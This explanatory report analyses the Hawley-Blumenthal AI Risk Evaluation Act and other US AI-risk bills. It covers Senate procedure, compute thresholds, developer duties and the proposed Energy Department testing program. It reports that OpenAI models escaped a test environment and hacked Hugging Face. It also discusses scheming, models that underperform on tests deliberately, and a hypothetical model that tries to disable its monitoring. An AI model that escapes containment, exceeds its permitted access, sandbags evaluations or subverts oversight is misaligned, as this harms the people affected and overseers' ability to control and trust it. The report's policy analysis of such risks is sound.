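# The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act and Bipartisan AI Risk Bills in the 119th Congress

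## How does a bill reach a vote, and what federal rules for advanced AI existed in 2025?

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025. The bill would require companies that build the most computation-heavy AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before releasing them. It is one of several bipartisan bills on the risks of advanced AI in the 119th Congress, which runs from January 2025 to January 2027. Others deal with whistleblowers at AI companies, government power to shut systems down, liability for AI agents (software that carries out tasks with little supervision), and a general federal framework. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

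Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills about AI since 2017, and fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research office. Almost all of the rest never got a vote. Following a Senate bill through the whole process helps explain why.

### From introduction to signature

Any senator can introduce a bill by submitting it to the clerks on the Senate floor, where it gets the next available number for that Congress. Other senators can cosponsor the bill, which shows support but does not by itself advance it. The Senate then refers the bill to a committee, nearly always the one with jurisdiction over the bill's main subject.

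Most bills stop in committee. Each committee receives far more bills than it could study, and its chair decides which ones get attention, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains. The chair may call a hearing, where outside witnesses discuss the proposal, though a bill can advance without one. The most important step is the markup, the meeting at which committee members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. A chair who dislikes a bill can block it by never scheduling a markup, which leaves it in committee until the Congress ends without any senator having to vote against it. A chair who supports a bill will usually wait until it has enough committee votes to pass, since committees rarely mark up bills they expect to fail.

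The Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation matters most for technology bills in the Senate. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs it, and Maria Cantwell of Washington is the ranking member, or senior Democrat. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Designated Chairman of Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*, from the start of the 119th Congress, lists 15 Republican and 13 Democratic members. Neither Hawley nor Blumenthal is among them, so neither could offer amendments or vote at a Commerce markup. John Thune of South Dakota, who is on the list, is also the Senate majority leader and has the most say over what happens to a bill after markup.

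A bill that clears committee goes onto the Senate's calendar, a list of bills the Senate may take up. Many stay there until they expire. The quick way to move a bill off the calendar is by unanimous consent, in which the majority leader or another senator asks the chamber to take up or pass the bill, and it does so if nobody objects. A single objection blocks the request. Often the leader doesn't ask because a senator has said in advance that they will object, which senators call a hold.

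After an objection, the bill can still pass, but much more slowly. Under Senate rules, a simple majority can't end debate on most questions, so opponents can filibuster, which means preventing a final vote by continuing to talk or threatening to. Supporters then need at least 16 senators to sign a motion for cloture, a formal limit on debate. The Senate votes on the motion two session days later, and it usually needs 60 of 100 votes. If it succeeds, up to 30 more hours of consideration follow. Supporters may have to do all this twice, first on whether to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. Final passage needs only a simple majority, but reaching it usually takes 60 votes and may use more than a week of floor time. A leader with nominations and spending bills waiting can reasonably decide that even a bill with 60 supporters isn't worth the time.

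According to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025), Republicans held 53 Senate seats in August 2025, and Democrats and the two independents who caucus with them held 47. A bill that every Republican supported would still need seven votes from the other side to reach 60, which is one practical reason to have a sponsor from each party. But bipartisan sponsorship gives nobody the power to call a markup or schedule a vote.

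In the House, by contrast, the majority party's leaders largely control the agenda, and a determined majority can pass a bill quickly. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, leads the chamber, and Hakeem Jeffries of New York leads its Democrats. The House considers most bills that reach its floor under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. In August 2025 the House had 219 Republicans, 212 Democrats and four empty seats, so passing a bill this way required about 70 Democratic votes even if every Republican supported it. The alternative is a special rule, in which the House Rules Committee sets the terms of debate for a particular bill. A bill then needs only a simple majority to pass. The majority party holds nine of the committee's 13 seats, and the committee generally does what the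 party's leaders want, so a bill that the Speaker doesn't want has little chance of getting a special rule.

Both chambers must pass identical text. If their versions differ, they trade amendments or appoint a conference committee to write a compromise. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber and rarely succeeds, so sponsors have to consider the president's views well before the bill reaches him. The president during the 119th Congress is Donald Trump, a Republican, whose party also controls the Senate and the House.

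Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) gives an example of these powers in use. In September 2026, Cruz told reporters that the Commerce Committee was working on a possible AI markup, but said, "the question is, do we get bipartisan agreement?" John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not think any AI proposal was far enough along for a floor vote and cited other priorities in a short work period. Neither senator announced opposition to a particular bill.

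Senators can sometimes bypass a reluctant committee chair by placing a bill directly on the Senate calendar. They can also offer its text as an amendment to another bill, because Senate amendments usually don't have to concern the same subject as the bill they amend. The most promising bills to amend are those that Congress feels obliged to pass every year. The Congressional Research Service found that nearly half of the AI measures that had become law by May 2025 were provisions in spending bills or the annual defense authorization. However, the people who negotiate the larger bill can easily drop such a provision.

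A bill can become law only during the Congress in which its sponsor introduced it. The 119th Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027, a changeover that Ballotpedia's *119th United States Congress* traces to the Twentieth Amendment. Any unfinished bill then lapses, and a sponsor who wants to try again must introduce a new bill with a new number. Departing members can still vote during the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November 2026 election and the end of the Congress.

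### The technical terms

The AI bills rely on several technical terms, including training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An AI model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Training is the long series of calculations that sets those weights. Lawmakers like to use training compute as a threshold because a company can estimate it before the model exists, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model can do until someone tests it. But training compute only measures how much calculation went into a system, so it is an indirect measure of whether the system is dangerous.

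An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do and how it behaves. Testers might check whether a model can find exploitable flaws in software or give a beginner useful help with a biological weapon. Red teaming is a type of evaluation in which testers act as attackers and try to make the system or its safeguards fail. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says its work with American and British government testers included joint red teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse.

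Loss of control means that an AI system acts against or outside what its operators intend, or resists their attempts to correct it. Scheming means that a system deceives its developers or operators, for instance by hiding its abilities or aims. A system can scheme even while its operators are fully able to switch it off. Scheming complicates evaluation because a model that deliberately does badly on a test will look safer than it is. Both terms are on the list of "adverse AI incidents" that S. 2938 would have the Energy Department study, according to FedScoop's report on the bill's introduction, *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*.

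### Federal oversight in September 2025

The federal government had imposed one duty on developers of the largest models, but it was no longer in force by September 2025. President Joe Biden created it on October 30, 2023, with Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defense, to have the Commerce Department require regular reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were, roughly, large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. One of the order's three examples of such a risk was a model that could evade human control through deception, so federal policy already included a version of the concern about scheming two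 years before S. 2938.

Companies had to tell the government about current and planned training runs, who held the model's weights and how they protected them from theft, and the results of red-team tests. Until the Commerce Department worked out a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report. A cluster of exactly that size would need about eleven and a half days at its theoretical maximum to reach 10^26 operations, though real training runs are slower.

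When Biden signed the order, reportedly no model in use had exceeded its threshold of 10^26. By May 2025 one model had, Grok-3 from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to an analysis that the Congressional Research Service cites. S. 2938 uses the same figure.

Under the reporting duty, a company had to share its own test results, but it needed no permission to release a model, and no agency had to test the model first. In the same order, Biden asked the Energy Department to plan its own tools for evaluating AI, covering at least nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure and energy-security threats. The idea of testing AI at that department therefore predates Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

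Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and the reporting requirements lapsed with it. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) included it in a list of 78. A president could end the requirements alone because they rested on an executive order. Repealing a statute would have required getting a bill through both chambers by the process described above. That durability is much of the case for putting such duties into law, and also a reason for opponents to resist harder.

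The government's AI testing body continued to operate after the order ended. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing. CAISI would reach voluntary agreements with developers and focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Lutnick did not present these examples as a complete list, but they did not include loss of control or scheming.

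CAISI also inherited the TRAINS Taskforce, a joint group for national-security testing. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Energy Department among its members, along with Defense, Homeland Security and others. Energy's specialists therefore already had a part in federal AI testing, under the Commerce Department's lead.

CAISI had access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under agreements the companies signed in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in return. On September 25, 2025, four days before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, NIST announced in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote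 Secure AI Innovation* (2025) that CAISI had helped both companies find security problems in their systems, and that both had made fixes as a result.

But the agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024). A company could presumably have withheld a model from the testers, or released it before they had finished, without breaking any law. Outsiders also couldn't check what the companies had promised, because NIST declined to share the texts, citing "commercial sensitivities", Nextgov/FCW reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). The administration expanded this voluntary system in 2026, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined by May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

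The Congressional Research Service found that, as of June 2025, Congress had passed no law giving an agency broad power to regulate how companies develop or use AI. It also found that many pending bills favored voluntary guidelines or reports on tests that companies ran themselves. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed compulsory federal testing two months after the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that prioritized innovation and removing barriers.

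## What would the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act require of developers?

Hawley and Blumenthal gave Axios a memo and a short description of their bill on the day they introduced it. The description contrasted the bill with proposals that "would take a hands-off approach to AI" (Axios, *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, 2025). Hawley's press release, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), covered jobs and civil liberties as much as security. In it, Hawley complained that the risks of Big Tech's products were growing "unchecked and underreported". Blumenthal accused AI companies of rushing unsafe products to market with little testing, and wanted a federal body to look for threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties.

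The senators made a more specific argument a year later, in a September 2026 letter asking congressional leaders for a vote. They wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and pointed to swarms of AI agents that had hacked into public websites and systems (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, is a short bill with five sections, and only section 4 puts duties on companies. Its stated purpose is to give Congress test data for deciding how to regulate AI, so the bill is a first step that leaves most regulation for later.

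### Which systems count as advanced

The bill applies to "advanced" AI systems, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (calculations on whole numbers or decimals). Training computation is the only criterion, regardless of a system's purpose or how dangerous it is.

A rule of thumb gives a decent estimate of the computation behind a language model. Erben and three coauthors explain it in a study for the European Commission, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). Developers train these models on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (the parameters are essentially the model's weights). Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. So the total is roughly:

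training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the bill would cover it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^25, a little over a third of the threshold, so the bill would not cover it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is about the size of the second model. The rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 for it, about 6 percent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation.

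Many newer models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the network is active for any given token. Only the active parameters should count in the formula, so the number used is much smaller than the advertised one. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) that its V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens.

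| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical large model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Hypothetical smaller model | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, main training stage | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | No |

Counting all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek's model would give about 3.2 × 10^26 operations and wrongly put it over the bill's threshold. DeepSeek estimated that the model was only three to six months behind the leading models on reasoning tests. A model can therefore be fairly close to the frontier with a tenth of the computation that would make it subject to S. 2938.

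Companies can also calculate the figure from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the top speed of each chip, the length of the training run and the share of top speed the chips achieve in practice. Erben and colleagues put the top speed of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, at close to 10^15 operations per second, and typical use at 20 to 60 percent of that. At 40 percent, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. xAI had a cluster of that size by July 2024. So by the time Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, the richest companies could easily reach the threshold, though it was still far beyond what a university or a small startup could manage.

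S. 2938 has no rule on whether computation used after the main training stage counts toward its 10^26 threshold. Developers usually train a model further after that stage, for example by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, a state law on frontier models, on the same day that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938. SB 53 has the same threshold, but its definition expressly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Counting later training would make no difference in DeepSeek's case unless that training took more than nine times as much computation as the main stage, but it could easily decide whether S. 2938 covers a model at 8 × 10^25 after the main stage.

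Whether a model exceeds the threshold could also depend on whether a company must count experiments it later abandons, or the computation used to write training data with another model. Erben and colleagues suggest leaving both out and counting only the work that directly changes the finished model's parameters. But they acknowledge that the EU's AI Act mentions synthetic data generation among the activities that should count. (The EU's own threshold for extra duties is 10^25, a tenth of the one in S. 2938.) The Department of Energy would have to settle such questions with little help from the bill, whose definition of "computing power" refers to resources used to train, validate, deploy and run models. Since the threshold concerns how a system "was trained", the computation used to answer customers' questions presumably wouldn't count.

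The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition of an advanced system, perhaps one based on what a model can do. But it would take effect only if the Secretary issued it as a rule and sent the rule to Congress, and Congress then enacted a joint resolution approving it. A joint resolution goes through the same process as a bill, and Hawley and Blumenthal included no fast-track procedure, so it would normally need 60 votes in the Senate.

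Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary couldn't raise the 10^26 threshold to spare a company, or lower it to cover a worrying new model, without Congress's approval. This is more cautious than Biden's executive order, which let the Commerce Department change the same figure by itself. But Congress can always change a law by passing another one, so the clause would add little to its power and would mainly give the Secretary a formal way to request changes.

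### Who counts as a developer

A covered developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The definition also covers taking steps to start a training run, so the duties could begin months before there is a finished model to test and before the system has used 10^26 operations. Coverage would presumably depend on the company's plans, and the company could estimate the total operations in advance with the formula above. California's law similarly reaches companies that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to *California's SB 53* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group.

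The phrase "substantially modifies" might extend the bill to companies that are not usually considered frontier developers. For example, a startup may well be a covered developer if it takes an openly released model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, retrains it for legal work, and sells the result. The Secretary could then ask the startup for the original training data, which it has never had. The bill does not define a substantial modification or make an exception for this situation. It also sets no minimum company size, whereas California's law has a separate category for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

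### What they would have to do before release

Each covered developer would have two duties: to take part in the Energy Department's program, and to give the Secretary, on request, whatever materials and information the program needs. The bill lists what the Secretary might ask for:

- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- its weights or other adjustable parameters
- the "interface engine" or other implementation of the system
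- detailed information about its training, architecture or other aspects

The duty to hand over model weights goes much further than the voluntary agreements that gave CAISI access to new models. Someone with the weights can run a model without the company's help and remove its safeguards. For a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, which keeps its best weights secret, they may be the most valuable thing it owns. However, the duty applies only "on request", so a developer could comply without handing over its weights if the Secretary never asked for them.

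In *Review* (Coyle, 2025), Patrick Coyle, who writes a blog on chemical-facility security, was concerned that the bill has no language to stop the department from sharing this material, either on its own initiative or in response to a Freedom of Information Act request. Federal law already exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from disclosure under those requests. The risk of theft seems harder to dismiss, since the bill has no security standard for storing weights.

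No one could deploy an advanced system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying with both duties. "Deploy" means to release, sell or otherwise provide access to a system outside the developer's custody, including by open-source release. A company that used an advanced system only among its own staff wouldn't be deploying it, but would still have to take part in the program because that duty doesn't depend on deployment.

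The phrase about custody doesn't clearly cover the most common way of selling AI. ChatGPT's customers, for example, use a model over the internet while it stays on servers OpenAI controls. The senators surely meant to include this, and "otherwise provide access" is broad enough to do it. But a company's lawyers could argue that such a system never leaves the developer's custody, a doubt that one more sentence in the definition would have removed.

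### No pass mark

Under S. 2938, a developer can legally deploy a model once it has taken part in the bill's evaluation program and handed over what the Secretary asked for. The bill sets no safety criteria and does not require government clearance. News coverage made this part sound stricter. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described a ban on deploying a model until it "meets the bill's required safety criteria", with a daily fine for operating without "government clearance".

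If the department's testers found that a new model could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, the department would describe the risk in a report to the company and could recommend safeguards. A company that had cooperated fully could still release the model the next day without breaking this law. Releasing a model without joining the program would violate the law, even if the model were harmless.

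The Secretary might still be able to slow a release. The bill sets no limit on the number of requests and no deadline for finishing a test, so a Secretary worried about a model could keep asking for more material. The company would then have to decide whether to risk releasing the model while a request was outstanding. FedScoop reported that systems would have to wait until their developers had demonstrated compliance, but the bill has no procedure for demonstrating it, such as a certificate from the department.

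The bill also leaves unclear what participation means. The department must "offer" testing, which usually implies a choice, but developers must participate in the program that offers it. The sensible reading is that developers have to accept the tests. It is unclear whether they would also have to wait for the results before releasing a system, though the sponsors' talk of guaranteed testing suggests that the sponsors expected at least some testing before release.

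Coyle thinks that the duty to supply information, backed by a fine, already amounts to regulation in practice and would certainly grow into active regulation. He notes that nothing in the bill forbids the department from regulating, but a federal agency needs a law that gives it the power to regulate. I take his first claim more seriously than his second, because a company facing open-ended requests might well change a model to please the testers, even though they couldn't order it to.

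### The fine

A developer that broke either duty, or deployed without complying, would be fined at least $1 million per day. A company that released a covered model without joining the program and took 30 days to comply would owe at least $30 million.

The $30 million figure assumes the simplest way of counting. If a court treated the company's failure to take part and its illegal deployment as separate violations, the minimum would double to $60 million. The company's duty to take part would probably have begun when it started training the model, which could add months of penalties. It is also unclear whether a company with two unregistered models would pay twice.

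The bill sets no maximum fine and no lower rate for small mistakes. A developer that sent one requested document a week late could face the same daily minimum as one that refused to cooperate. The bill also sets no deadline for answering a request, so it would be hard to tell which day a slow answer became a violation. It does not provide for a warning or a period to fix the problem.

The bill also doesn't specify who would impose or collect the fine. A general federal provision, *Mode of recovery* in the U.S. Code, fills part of this gap by allowing a civil lawsuit to recover a civil fine when Congress hasn't specified a method. So the government could presumably sue the developer. But the bill never calls the fine civil, and "shall be fined" is also common wording in criminal laws.

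The bill would give the department 90 days after enactment to set up the program, but it sets no later start date for developers' duties. Read literally, the ban would apply before developers had a program to join. The bill also has no exemption for models already on the market. A court would probably look for a reading that didn't punish companies for failing to join a program that didn't exist yet, but it would be better for the bill itself to set a workable start date.

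### What the Energy Department would do

The bill gives the new Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program eight activities:

1. Offer standardized and classified tests to collect data on how likely a given system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident".
2. Test systems against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) at least as strong as the attacks expected in the real world, with red teams about as skilled as sophisticated attackers.
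3. Where feasible, set up classified assessments by independent outsiders, and blind evaluations.
4. Give participants a formal report on the risks and safety measures that the tests identify.
5. Use the test data to develop recommended containment protocols, contingency plans and ways to reduce the risks.
6. Inform the creation of standards, guidelines and options for regulation.
7. Help Congress work out whether controlled AI systems could reach superintelligence, escape human oversight or threaten humanity's existence.
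8. Develop options for government oversight to prevent or manage superintelligence, if it seems likely to arise.

The options in the last item include "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Nationalization would mean the government taking ownership of AI companies or their systems. The clause only tells the department to develop proposals, and it would not give the Secretary power to seize anything.

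Blumenthal said in the press release that the program would give the public information about AI, but the bill does not require anyone to publish the results. Developers would get reports on their systems and Congress would get the department's recommendations, while much of the testing would be classified. Coyle also noted that the bill includes no new funding, so unless Congress provided money separately, the department would have to pay for expert red teams from its existing budget.

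### The incidents it would look for

The bill defines an adverse AI incident as one that involves a loss-of-control scenario, scheming, a threat to critical infrastructure, or a risk that a foreign adversary, terrorist group or other enemy of the US government will weaponize a system. An attempt to cause such an incident also counts, as does "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The "and" is probably a drafting error, because it could mean that a system that eliminated millions of jobs would count only if it also damaged civil liberties and competition.

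The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario has seven parts, and a system needs to meet only one. It could:

- behave contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviate from rules that its designers or operators established
- alter its operating rules or safety constraints without authorization
- operate beyond the scope that people intended
- pursue goals different from the intended ones
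- subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- otherwise behave unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity

Only the last part of the definition requires harm. On a literal reading, a chatbot that answers in English after a user's company has told it to use French has produced a loss-of-control scenario, because it is behaving contrary to its instructions. This would be a serious defect if the law punished companies for each incident, but the definition only guides what the testers study, and developers have no duty to report incidents. The more likely problem is muddled data, if testers counted trivial errors together with attempts to avoid shutdown.

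The bill defines scheming more narrowly, as behavior "to deceive human designers or operators", including hiding a system's true capabilities and objectives or trying to subvert oversight or shutdown. The definition would cover a model that deliberately failed a test of its hacking skills but not one that made an honest mistake. The bill leaves the department to work out how to tell the two apart.

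The Act defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that meets three conditions or could easily be modified to meet them. It must be able to operate autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments while pursuing broad objectives. It must be able to match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. And it must have the potential to modify or enhance itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control. A system could meet the second condition just by matching humans, although people often use the word for something far more intelligent than any human.

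Developers' duties under the bill depend on the 10^26 threshold, not on the definition of superintelligence, although the trade publication MeriTalk gave systems that "may attain superintelligence" as an example of what the bill covers. The definition matters for the studies and proposals that the department would prepare for Congress.

### The plan for permanent rules

Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight of advanced AI. If the department took all 90 days allowed to set up the program, it would have only about nine months, and no new money, to hire testers, examine models and turn the findings into a plan.

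The plan would have to summarize the test results, including any signs that systems could replicate themselves or automate AI development. The Secretary would then recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on those results. A licensing requirement could make release depend on how a system performs, which S. 2938 doesn't do, but Congress would have to pass another law to create one.

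The Secretary would also have to outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically and continuously, and advise whether oversight needed more money or a new agency. The plan would cover how to keep the rules effective as developers learn to get more from the same computation, and what the government could do if testing revealed an imminent danger. The department would update the plan at least once a year while the program lasted.

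The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The duties in section 4 have no end date, so if the program expired, the law would still forbid companies to deploy advanced systems without taking part in it.

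## Would the act's testing program have caught the risks it names?

S. 2938 uses a single threshold, 10^26 operations, to select the systems that the Energy Department would test. Very few models exceeded it in September 2025, and those were not necessarily the most capable.

### Models above and below the threshold

In mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10^25 operations in training. It had numerical estimates for most of them, and only two were above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was at 6.4 × 10^25. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than that, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). So the bill might well not have covered OpenAI's flagship model of the time.

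These figures are rough, though. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's training compute from benchmark scores, and its method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose training compute it knew. If the true figure for GPT-4.5 was 2.2 times the estimate, the model used 1.4 × 10^26 operations and the bill would have covered it.

OpenAI got a better model from less computation by concentrating on post-training, the reinforcement learning and other training that follows the main stage. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much computation in the main stage as in post-training. Epoch AI estimates that newer techniques for teaching models to reason let a developer cut computation in the main stage about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustrative example, $22 million of training could match what had previously cost $202 million. Epoch still expected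 OpenAI's next flagship to need more computation than GPT-4.5, because the easy gains from post-training would soon run out.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is another way to stay below the threshold. The evidence in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is patchy, but it suggests that distillation cuts the computation needed for broad abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The savings can be much larger for a narrow skill. One distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 model has 7 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as R1 uses at a time. It scored 92.8 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, against R1's 97.3 percent, but only 49.1 percent on graduate-level science questions, against R1's 71.5 percent. A narrow skill may be enough for the bill's weaponization risk, because a small model that was good only at breaking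 into computers could be dangerous even if it was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

Developers can also make up for less training by letting a model compute for longer when it answers. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. None of the threshold rules the paper reviews imposes duties based on that later computation, and S. 2938 wouldn't either.

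Developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of the yearly reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold. At those rates, an ability that took 10^26 operations when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill would have taken between 1.7 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^25 a year later. Over the program's planned seven years, even the slowest rate would reduce the computation needed to about 5 × 10^22 operations.

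Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models above the 10^26 threshold would grow from about 10 by 2026 to about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, its conservative scenario gave 10 models and its aggressive scenario gave 80. Outsiders can't easily check the projection against a real count, because developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes.

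The Energy Department would therefore have reason to raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable, but also to lower it to keep catching dangerous models. It would need Congress's approval for either change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Hooker's criticism is strongest against a law that uses a threshold to keep dangerous models off the market. Hawley and Blumenthal mainly wanted information for Congress, and testing the largest models may be enough for that. Epoch AI thinks computation is still the biggest factor in which companies lead, so new abilities will often appear in large models first. It also expects any frontier ability to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Tests of the largest models could therefore give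 Congress some months of warning about what smaller models will soon do.

Even so, a trigger based on a company's total spending on computing would probably have worked better. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while the training run for its flagship model shrank. A spending test would have kept GPT-5 in the program regardless of how OpenAI trained it.

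### Systems that never leave the company

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, published an assessment of the bill in November 2025. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) calls the bill "a great first step" but criticizes it for not requiring companies to disclose anything before training a system or using it internally.

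A developer's duties under the bill can begin with a training run, so the Secretary could ask about a system that is still in training. But the developer would not have to volunteer anything, so the Secretary would need to know what to ask about.

In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment hacked the AI startup Hugging Face. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* described the hack as inadvertent and autonomous, and reported that House members from both parties cited it when they introduced a bill to let the government shut down dangerous systems. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) also linked the bill to the hack.

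If S. 2938 had been law and the models had used more than 10^26 operations, OpenAI would already have been in the testing program. The ban on deployment would have made no difference, because the bill defines deployment as something a developer does to provide access, which doesn't cover a model that breaks out by itself. The bill also would not have required the Energy Department to test the models before OpenAI's own staff did, and it sets no security standard for a company's internal tests.

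If federal testers had examined the models early enough, they might have noticed the models' tendency to break out. They could then have recommended stronger containment, but OpenAI would have been free to reject the recommendation. After the hack, the Secretary could have demanded records and threatened fines if OpenAI refused. But the Secretary would first have had to learn of the hack, and S. 2938 doesn't require anyone to report hacks.

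Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has urged lawmakers to supplement pre-release testing with this kind of reporting. "Pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough," he said, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill already defines an adverse AI incident at length, so its sponsors could have added a reporting duty in a sentence or two.

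### What the testers would count

The Hugging Face hack would clearly meet the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario, since the models operated beyond the scope people intended. But trivial errors would meet it too, and counting them could make the program's estimate of each system's risk useless.

Suppose testers run a model through 1,000 tasks. It breaks a formatting rule in 200 of them and tries to switch off its monitoring software in one other task, so its incident rate is 20.1 percent. A second model makes the same formatting mistakes but never tries to switch off the software, so its rate is 20 percent. A legislator who saw only the totals would think the two models were about equally safe.

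There is a reasonable case for a wide definition at this stage, because nobody knows which small deviations are early signs of serious ones, and a narrow definition might leave out a failure no one has thought of yet. The testers could also report each of the definition's seven parts separately, as any competent team would. The Energy Department could fix this problem without going back to Congress.

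Laboratory tests are a poor way to study some of the other harms in the bill. Whether a model erodes the labor market depends on its price, how many employers adopt it and what the people it replaces do next. The department could test whether a model can do an accountant's work, but it couldn't observe the effect on accountants until after its release. The same is true of economic competition and, to a large extent, civil liberties. Job losses, which Hawley and Blumenthal both stressed when they introduced the bill, are among the harms their program is least suited to catch.

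### Models that recognize a test

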